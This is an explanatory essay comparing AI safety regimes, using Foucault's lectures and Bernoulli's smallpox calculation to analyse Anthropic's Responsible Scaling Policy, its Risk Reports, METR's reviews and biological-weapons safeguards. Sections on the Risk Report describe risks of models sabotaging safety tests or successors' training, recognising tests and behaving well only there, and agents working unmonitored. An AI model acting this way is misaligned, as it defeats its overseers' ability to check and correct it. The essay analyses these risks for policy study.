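# Do AI safety regimes steer deployment or prohibit capabilities?

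## Forbidding, correcting and tolerating within limits

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them for work ranging from writing software to answering questions about biology, and some of the abilities that make them useful also make them dangerous. A model that can help a laboratory design a vaccine may also be able to help someone make a virus more infectious, and one that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for a thief. Companies and governments have written many rules for such models during the 2020s, and the rules differ in whether they forbid a dangerous ability or manage its use.

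In the virus example, a government could outlaw any model with that ability and punish a company that trained one. It could instead send inspectors to examine how the company's staff test their models, and make them fix whatever falls short. Or the company could leave the ability in the model but refuse most requests that touch on it, let approved laboratories use it, and search its records for signs of misuse. This last approach steers deployment by adjusting who may use a risky capability, for what, and under which safeguards and monitoring.

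Deployment means making a trained model available for use. Internal deployment is use inside the company that built the model, and it can begin well before public release. A rule that covers only public release therefore leaves a company free to use a dangerous model internally.

Rules of this kind usually take effect at a threshold. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, for instance the point at which a model could give a person with ordinary scientific training serious help towards a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a stated likelihood and severity of harm that must not be exceeded, and some older industries express theirs as a number. Testers can check an ability fairly directly by setting the model tasks, but to check a risk they must also estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, what those people could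 do without it and how often the safeguards would fail. Two models with the same ability can fall on opposite sides of a risk threshold if one has better safeguards.

### Theft and disease in Foucault's lectures

The contrast between forbidding a danger and managing it is much older than AI. The French philosopher Michel Foucault set out three ways of dealing with a danger in *Security, Territory, Population*, his 1978 lectures in Paris. He began on 11 January with the example of a law against stealing.

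Under prohibition, the law forbids an act, such as theft, and sets a punishment for it, such as a fine, banishment or hanging. Every act is either permitted or forbidden. Discipline keeps the same law but also makes people or organisations conform to a set norm through inspection, examination and correction. Officials watch and check people before anyone has stolen anything, and after a conviction the prison puts the thief to work and tries to reform him.

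In Foucault's third arrangement, the law, the surveillance and the prison remain, but the government now asks how many thefts to expect in a given town, whether famines raise the number and severe sentences lower it, and what theft and its repression each cost. If repression costs more than it saves, the government may prefer to tolerate a little more theft. It looks for the average it considers best and sets what Foucault called a "bandwidth of the acceptable" around it. He called this arrangement a security mechanism, in a sense unrelated to computer security. Those who run one estimate how often a danger occurs, weigh the cost of reducing it, and tolerate it within limits.

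Foucault was explicit that the government must not let the danger exceed the limit of the bandwidth. A security mechanism can therefore include a limit that reads exactly like a prohibition. It differs from a prohibition because someone set it by comparing costs and can reset it when those costs change.

Foucault's other example was disease. Medieval towns excluded lepers, using laws and religious rituals to separate them from everyone else. Towns responded to plague with quarantine, and still did so in the seventeenth century. Officials divided the town into a grid, told residents when they could go out and what they should eat, and made them open their homes to inspectors. In the eighteenth century, doctors began to inoculate people against smallpox. They asked how many people caught the disease, at what age, how many died, and how many the inoculation itself would kill.

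The same lecture describes a case closer to AI than either of these, a plan for enlarging the port of Nantes. Its author wanted a street to carry merchandise, but the street would also carry disease, thieves and possibly rioters. A sensible planner knew that he could reduce these but never remove them. A general-purpose model poses a similar problem. The knowledge that helps a vaccine designer overlaps with the knowledge that helps an attacker, so a company that removes one will often damage the other.

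A week later, on 18 January, Foucault discussed grain shortages. Until the middle of the eighteenth century, French officials had tried to prevent them by regulation. The physiocrats, a school of economists, wanted the government to work with the rise and fall of supply so that a shortage would in effect cancel itself out. This sort of policy works mainly by changing the conditions around a danger so that they limit it, whereas law forbids and discipline prescribes. Foucault saw the same pattern in inoculation, where a doctor gives the patient a small, controlled case of the disease to prevent a full one.

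The lecture of 25 January adds a distinction between norms set before observation and norms derived from it. This is useful for sorting AI rules, because inspection and risk management are easy to confuse. A drill instructor starts from a model of the best way to load a rifle, breaks it into movements and trains soldiers to perform them. Soldiers who can do it are normal and the rest are not. Those who studied smallpox derived their norm from death rates, first for the whole population and then for each age, region and occupation. When they found that children under three died at a far higher rate than others, they tried to bring that rate towards the general one.

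An AI company may well employ both an auditor who checks whether it followed its own written testing procedure and an engineer who measures how often a filter lets dangerous requests through, then tightens it where it fails most often. The auditor works from a norm, like the instructor, while the engineer works from frequencies.

### Bernoulli's calculation

Foucault's third model depends on calculation, and for smallpox the calculations survive. To inoculate a child, a doctor put matter from a smallpox pustule into the child's skin. This usually caused a mild illness and gave lifelong immunity, but occasionally it killed the child. In 1760 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli tried to calculate what would happen if everyone were inoculated at birth. Colleagues read his work aloud at the Academy of Sciences in Paris, according to Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological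 model revisited*, and the full memoir was published only in 1766. *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) is an abridged English translation with a commentary by the mathematical biologist Sally Blower.

Bernoulli knew from lists of deaths that smallpox caused about one death in thirteen and killed about one in eight of those who caught it. (Foucault quoted a death rate of 1 in 7.782 for the whole population, which looks like the rate among the infected.) Bernoulli did not know the victims' ages, so he assumed that, at any age, people who had not yet had smallpox had a 1 in *n* chance of catching it each year, and those who caught it had a 1 in *m* chance of dying. He set both *n* and *m* at 8.

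He applied these rates to a table of deaths by age that the astronomer Edmond Halley had drawn up for the city of Breslau, starting with 1,300 newborn children. Let ξ be the number still alive at age *x*, and *s* the number of those who have not yet had smallpox. In a short time *dx*, the group *s* loses the people who catch smallpox and its proportional share of the people who die of anything else:

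−ds = (s/n) dx + (s/ξ) × (−dξ − (s/mn) dx)

With both risks at one in eight, the solution is:

s = 8ξ / (7e^(x/8) + 1)

In the first year, for example, 1,000 of the 1,300 newborns survive to age one according to Halley's table, and 896 of those have not yet been infected according to the formula. An average of about 1,098 children were therefore at risk during the year. One eighth of them, 137, caught smallpox, and one eighth of those, about 17, died. Bernoulli repeated this step for every year up to 24 and arrived at 98 smallpox deaths among 1,300 births, or about 1 in 13. That agrees with the lists of deaths, but he had chosen both one-eighth rates with the known facts in view, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

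Next he supposed there was no smallpox. The 17 children would have lived, so 1,017 would have reached their first birthday, and other diseases would have kept killing the same proportion as before. Finally he accounted for deaths from inoculation by removing a fraction of the children at birth.

| Situation | Average length of life | Alive at 25, out of 1,300 births |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, no inoculation | 26 years 7 months | 565 |
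| No smallpox at all | 29 years 9 months | 644 |
| Everyone inoculated, 1 in 200 dies of it | 29 years 7 months | 641 |
| Everyone inoculated, 1 in 9.43 dies of it | 26 years 7 months | 576 |

Bernoulli considered one death in 200 inoculations very pessimistic, yet even that rate reduced the gain of more than three years by less than two months. The last row shows the break-even point. The 1,300 children live a total of 34,605 years with smallpox and 38,706 without it, so by this measure inoculation stops being worthwhile when its own deaths cancel the difference, at about one death in every 9.4 inoculations. *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation*, the public address that preceded the memoir, cited a London inoculation hospital that had recorded one death in 593 over four years. Bernoulli added that about one four-year-old in 661 would die in any given fortnight anyway, so it was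 unclear whether the operation had killed anyone.

Bernoulli's assumptions were wrong in detail. Dietz and Heesterbeek used later figures from Verona and The Hague to show that smallpox was least deadly at around age 15 and that the risk of catching it peaked at around seven. But the London death rate was some sixty times lower than the break-even rate, so only a very large error could have closed the gap. Inoculated children could also infect others, but Bernoulli and Blower report his estimate that natural smallpox was 32 times as great a source of infection as universal inoculation would be.

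His choice of what to count is more open to dispute. Bernoulli argued that inoculation would benefit society even at the break-even rate, where average life would be no longer than before, because the deaths would fall on infants, whom he described as useless to the State, and more people would be alive at 25. In the address he estimated that each additional subject would bring the king about 20 livres a year. Both arguments measure the benefit to the State. Bernoulli thought that a father should reach the same conclusion as a prince, but the argument about infants gives a father no reason to agree.

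The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert attacked the memoir at the Academy in November 1760. His objection is clearest in a note he published in 1761, which the translator of his 1768 memoir *On the Duration of Life* appended to that work. Suppose that a man can expect to live *a* more years, and that inoculation would add *c* years but carries a 1 in 300 risk of death. The usual method compares the gain, *c*, with the expected loss, *a*/300. For a man with thirty years ahead of him, the expected loss is about five weeks, so three extra years seem well worth the risk. D'Alembert denied that anyone could compare the two so simply, because the man runs the whole risk within a month, while the extra years come at the end of his life, when he may be too infirm to enjoy them. Nobody knew how much more weight to give an immediate risk, or how much less to give a distant year, and D'Alembert thought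 that any rule would be guesswork.

In the 1768 memoir, he imagined a lottery in which half the players die at once and the other half live for a hundred years. The average player gets fifty years, more than most adults can expect, yet probably few people would buy a ticket.

The 4,101 extra years in Bernoulli's figures belong to the hundred or so children, out of 1,300, whom smallpox would have killed, and come to about forty years each. Part of the objection is therefore mistaken, since inoculation does not add three years to everybody's old age. Bernoulli said that one could credit the benefit to the people saved or spread it over the whole generation, and he expected the first description to interest more people.

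The lottery remains after the correction. A king with millions of subjects does receive the average, but a father receives a single outcome, and if his child dies within the month, the death results from his own decision. D'Alembert favoured inoculation but held that the calculation alone could not settle whether a particular person should accept it.

A company that releases a model with a dangerous ability is in a position similar to the king's. It weighs benefits to a great many users against a small chance of very great harm, and the people harmed may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. Bernoulli had decades of burial records, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that has not yet happened, so analysts must estimate the rate from tests, comparisons with other dangers and judgement. Their error could be far larger than any Bernoulli risked.

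### Why one rulebook contains all three

Foucault argued that prohibition, discipline and security overlap in history rather than replace one another in turn. Courts that hanged servants for petty thefts from their masters' houses were already considering frequency, he argued, because the likelihood of such a theft was what made it important. Prisons that tried to correct inmates were already judging the chance that they would reoffend.

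Security mechanisms in turn depend on law and discipline, so they multiply both laws and inspections. To supervise offenders after their release, a state needs statutes, decrees and circulars, and Foucault spoke of a real "inflation" of the legal code. To decide who is dangerous, officials need to watch people, diagnose them and sort them into types. Foucault also observed that although cost had become the main question in the penal system of his day, the open conflicts were over discipline.

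AI rules should show the same mixture. A company that keeps a risky ability in its model and steers its use will still forbid some requests outright. It will also check the identity of researchers to whom it gives wider access, employ people to read usage records, and perhaps invite outside assessors to examine the whole arrangement. Classifying a regime therefore requires identifying which mechanism dominates and how the others support it. Counting the bans and audits in its rulebook helps little with this.

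Foucault gave no way to measure which mechanism dominates, and he described his opening proposals as statements of intent, not theorems. An obvious weakness of his scheme is that almost any ban has some weighing of trade-offs behind it, so a determined reader could find a security mechanism everywhere. A better test is whether a company keeps a limit even when it loses business by doing so, in which case the limit is a real prohibition. If the company abandons the limit because a rival has released a similar model, the limit was subject to trade-offs all along, however absolute its wording.

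Foucault's scheme needs adjusting for AI because he was mostly describing how states govern their populations. With AI, a state governs a company and the company governs its users, possibly in different ways. A law can discipline a developer through compulsory reports and inspections, while the developer tolerates some misuse by its users and tries to keep its frequency within limits. An observer who looked at only one level would misjudge the regime.

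### Four questions for each case

Four questions make the comparison workable across company policies, laws and government orders.

1. What does the rule govern: a capability, a model, a developer, a use or a user? A ban on making biological weapons with AI governs a use, and every model can keep its knowledge of biology. A ban on training any model that could help make them governs a capability, and it catches the developer even if nobody ever misuses the model.

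2. What happens at the limit? The developer may have to stop, to correct something or to adjust the terms of use. A stop does not always amount to a prohibition. Biologists who suspended certain recombinant-DNA experiments in the 1970s later resumed them under safety rules, and a developer that halts a release until its safeguards improve is being corrected, provided that the improvement really is the condition for going ahead.

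3. Is the limit fixed, or does someone weigh it against costs? Here the wording matters less than who can change the limit, and for what reasons. Competition from other companies, the benefits to users and the expense of safeguards are all costs in this sense. A limit that its author can relax by citing any of them belongs to Foucault's third model.

4. What does anyone watch afterwards? To enforce a prohibition, officials look for breaches, and to enforce a norm, inspectors look for departures from it. To keep a danger within a bandwidth, somebody has to count. Bernoulli saw this in 1760, when he proposed that a public hospital for orphans inoculate every child who was fit for it and publish authenticated registers of the results each year. The registers would have told the state how many children inoculation actually killed, and doctors could have used them to improve the method. Without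 some equivalent, a company or government that tolerates a risk from AI cannot know whether the risk is still within the limits it has set.

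## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from a promise to pause to a weighing of risks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, issued one of the first in September 2023. It is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, after the practice of "scaling" models with more computing power and data. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic has rewritten it several times. In early versions, the company promised to stop if its safeguards were not ready. Since February 2026, it has instead regularly published assessments of the risk it is taking and explained why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

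### How the 2023 version worked

The policy consisted of if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to put specified safeguards in place if a model reached a specified level of ability. Anthropic (2026) later gave an example in its announcement of version 3.0. If a model knew enough biology to help make dangerous weapons, the company would need stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run a copy.

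Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 1 was for systems with no serious potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program, and level 2 covered the chatbots of 2023. A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined, but promised to write the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below.

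Staff had to test a model every three months and whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines raw computing power with improvements in training methods. Staff were supposed to design the tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Since six is more than four, a model that had just tested as safe should not have reached that level before its next test. If a model did reach it, Anthropic could not deploy it without the level 3 safeguards, and had to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not yet keep them secure.

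The promise to pause was a conditional prohibition. Anthropic was not supposed to consider how much a delay would cost, how many people the model would help or what a competitor was about to release. Unlike with an ordinary ban, Anthropic could end the prohibition itself by finishing the safeguards, and nobody outside the company could punish a breach.

The testing schedule was discipline in Foucault's sense, which corrects conduct to fit a rule, and Anthropic soon fell short of it. Anthropic (2026) listed the lapses of the first year. It had completed one set of tests three days late. Some tests lacked standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain staff had not designed them to establish the sixfold margin, because their methods could not predict it with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. It began tracking the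 gaps in technique, but it mostly changed the rules rather than its conduct, doubling the interval between tests to six months and replacing the sixfold margin with a looser requirement.

The first version also had an escape clause. If a reckless actor such as a rogue state seemed about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially after consulting governments. Version 2, in October 2024, had a much wider clause in a footnote. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if any other developer, even an ordinary competitor, had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's own model would then add little to the existing danger. The company would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate, but it no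 longer needed an emergency to release itself from the promise.

Version 2 was softer in other ways. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold and had the level 3 safeguards. If it could not put those safeguards in place immediately, it would take interim steps to reduce the risk. Version 2.1, in March 2025, had already dropped the promise to write each level's tests in advance. Version 2.2 followed on 14 May and excluded sophisticated insiders from the people level 3 security had to protect against. Anthropic activated level 3 for the first time that month. It defended the exclusion by arguing that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected it. This may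 be correct, but the change shows how easily a company that sets its own limits can move them just before they apply.

### Pauses done right, or risk management done wrong

The 2023 design divided people who worried about the same dangers. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, defended it in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Campaigners were then calling for a pause in AI development, often without saying what would end it. Hubinger replied that anyone who wants a temporary pause must have some condition for resuming in mind, and could ask companies to write that condition into their policies. He also expected companies and governments to accept such a rule more readily than an immediate pause, because it would put only future profits at risk.

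Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, disagreed in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). In established industries, he argued, a company first states how much risk is acceptable, as a likelihood and a severity, and then shows that its risk is below that limit. Anthropic had defined level 3 by a "substantial" increase in risk without saying how large. Campos thought the name "responsible scaling policy" gave false reassurance and suggested calling such documents voluntary safety commitments.

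Holden Karnofsky later made the general case for Hubinger's side in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He argued that people who disagree about how soon a dangerous ability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and that developers need not slow down for dangers that never appear. The commitments he proposed included delaying deployment or development, if necessary, until the safeguards were ready.

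Anthropic's experience partly supported both positions. Its engineers built better filters because they had to meet the level 3 standard before a launch, which is how Hubinger's mechanism was supposed to work, and Anthropic described the cost to the company as reasonable. However, it found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Campos had warned about vague thresholds, but I doubt that a numerical limit would have saved the policy, because Anthropic would have had to turn the same unclear results into a probability before applying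 it.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic replaced the policy before reaching a level where keeping the promise would have required a major sacrifice. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, called it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the general commitment to pause. It instead listed what the company would do regardless of its rivals and, separately, what it thought the whole industry ought to do. The table summarises both lists as of version 3.4, the latest revision, which took effect on 8 July.

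| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as the level 3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
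| A model can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security against most state hackers |
| Models have enough access and skill to sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in public reports | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
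| Models can replace Anthropic's researchers, or AI research doubles the pace of progress | Research on security, full records of AI development, alignment assessments, stronger attacks on its own safeguards | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The "strong argument" in the right-hand column replaced the fixed lists of safeguards. Anthropic had decided that such lists were too rigid for abilities that did not exist yet, so a developer may now argue from whatever evidence it has. The company admitted that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thought that outside bodies should ideally judge these arguments. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's own assessment is adequate.

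They make that decision in a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, state whether it has crossed any threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. It described the policy's overall aim as ensuring that the benefits of its models exceed their costs. Foucault placed this calculation at the centre of a security mechanism, and here the company that earns money from the models performs it.

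Anthropic may go ahead even if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry. It can justify this on the basis of marginal risk, the risk that its models add to what already exists. If it does, it must compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must also approve the report.

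Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it grades but does not treat as binding. One goal was to find ways to bypass its own biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set this goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027 and met it on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. Non-binding goals can evidently lead to safety work, but a company will find it easier to meet goals it chose for being achievable, and this one did not require Anthropic to hold back a model.

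In an appendix, Anthropic still makes a conditional promise to delay. If it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the research threshold in the table's last row, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and it cannot match them. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up but not necessarily a delay. The promise to delay reads like a prohibition while it applies, but it is a limit subject to trade-offs because a rival's progress can remove it.

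The later revisions were smaller, and some made the policy stricter. For example, version 3.0 had limited the threshold for new weapons to catastrophes far worse than COVID-19, and version 3.3 extended it to catastrophes comparable to COVID-19. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic could pause whenever it saw fit.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses the ability to do safety research on the best models. The company conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

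Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the requirements of the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND had said that its top security standard for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was currently impossible to meet and would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed such measures, but US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 so that compliance was easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

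The collective-action argument has force, since a pause by one company protects nobody from the others. But it depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and Anthropic is badly placed to judge that impartially. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument to justify continuing.

Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, argued for the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post, he expected people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. An executive told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety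 restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated.

Readers on the forum LessWrong remembered the old policy differently. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment, unlike vaguer promises, and had told him to hold the company to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed consistent over time. Another reader disputed that exception, citing Karnofsky's report on if-then commitments.

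In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. He asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises and how much it had benefited from people who acted on them. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin later listed version 3 among reasons to doubt the company, because it dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic could not provide assurance about risk. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including its strict biological filters and the delay of a model called Mythos.

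Karnofsky is right about the text, because the footnote in version 2 already allowed for retreat. But to use it, Anthropic would have had to announce that a rival had created a serious danger and that Anthropic was lowering its own safeguards in response. Under version 3, Anthropic can continue by default and needs a special reason to pause. Employees, customers and legislators who had relied on the earlier promise lost something through this change, whether or not they had read the footnote.

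### The August 2026 Risk Report

The second Risk Report is a good test of whether Anthropic can measure the risk it tolerates. Published on 14 August 2026, it covers the period up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The specific concern is that a model used inside Anthropic could sabotage safety tests or the training of later models, making a catastrophe more likely.

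Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has no past cases to count, so it argues through a chain of claims. It says the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. It calls severe undetected misalignment "very unlikely". If a model did have such misalignment throughout its behaviour, the report considers safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

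Four pieces of evidence support the claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of the actual training process, and an assessment of the finished models' behaviour. Anthropic considers each fairly reassuring on its own, but together they justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all fail for the same reason. For instance, if models can recognise tests and behave well in them, both the assessment of the finished models and the good record of earlier models become less reliable.

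METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version, and the company could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

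The reviewers' reason matters more than their agreement, because limits on what models can do expire as Anthropic continually improves them. If risk is low only because of those limits, that is little evidence that the safeguards work. Under the policy, an early safety argument can rely heavily on the limits of what models can do, but it should shift to other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

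That other evidence is hard to collect. Anthropic listed among the report's limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes. It had already reported in 2025, in the system card published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the model sometimes said it suspected a test. A tester who counts bad actions in an evaluation therefore cannot assume that the same rate holds in ordinary use, although this does not show that the model would have behaved worse if it had not suspected a test.

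Anthropic has also misjudged things that were much easier to check. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, it did not notice that its biological-weapons filters were not running on a large body of contractors' conversations. After disclosing the gap, it revised its February assessment of that risk for the worse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The February assessment had therefore wrongly assumed that the filters were fully running.

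Outsiders know about this failure because Anthropic published it. Anthropic also disclosed in the report that, in one instance, AI agents had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz discusses this and several other admissions in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Such reports can record failures and let critics examine the reasoning, but they have not yet produced anything like a measured rate of catastrophic risk. "Low" is still a judgement by the company's staff, and METR agreed with it for somewhat different reasons.

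### Crossing the research threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in the last row of the table. The declaration was in an amended prospectus it filed with the US financial regulator on 10 November. On the eve of Anthropic's stock-market listing, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's Swedish summary, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

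This threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research. A doubled pace means two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a doubled pace would give 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress. Anthropic can count a doubling that it expects or has observed, but the trend must also seem likely to accelerate further.

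Anthropic had found this threshold hard to define. It clarified the wording in April and changed it again in July to exclude a case in which AI research merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. It had also found it hard to apply an older threshold, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which version 3.0 dropped. On 10 February, two weeks before that version, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the older threshold but admitted that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective.

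Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR also reviewed that section, with access to unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet".

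METR published a broader investigation on the same day. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

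Anthropic's statements changed within weeks. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Eight days later it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, and did not specify which future models it meant.

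Basing the decision on a forecast is sensible here, because benchmark results come after the research that produced them. But it also makes the decision almost impossible for an outsider to verify while the forecasts are secret.

Under the 2023 design, crossing a threshold without the required safeguards would have meant a pause. In November 2026 it meant that Anthropic had to take the measures in its own column of the table: ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, systematic assessments of its models and better attacks on its own safeguards. It had started the security projects by April and met the goal for attacks on its filters in October. It must also obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model above the threshold and omits important information from the public version. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the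 implications". The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, and its chair Max Tegmark condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei called the step proactive and denied that any incident had prompted it. The threshold did not automatically require a delay. Anthropic would have had to delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build a comparable model, but Amodei said the leading US companies were often only a few months apart.

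## Biological-weapons safeguards on models in public use

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under the level 3 safeguards of its Responsible Scaling Policy, although its staff could not tell whether the model would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs programs for users, with similar uncertainty and similar protections. Both companies left the biological knowledge in their models and tried to control who could use it.

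### Two releases under uncertainty

Anthropic had already set the threshold for these safeguards at significant help with biological weapons for people with basic technical training. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though the results did not prove that it had. It therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution and said it might remove them if further testing placed the model below the threshold.

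OpenAI's equivalent policy is the Preparedness Framework. The version then in force tracked three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and set two thresholds for each. In biology, a model has High capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. A model has Critical capability if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention. OpenAI then also needs safeguards during development, because such a model could do harm before release. The framework does not quantify "sufficiently". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation.

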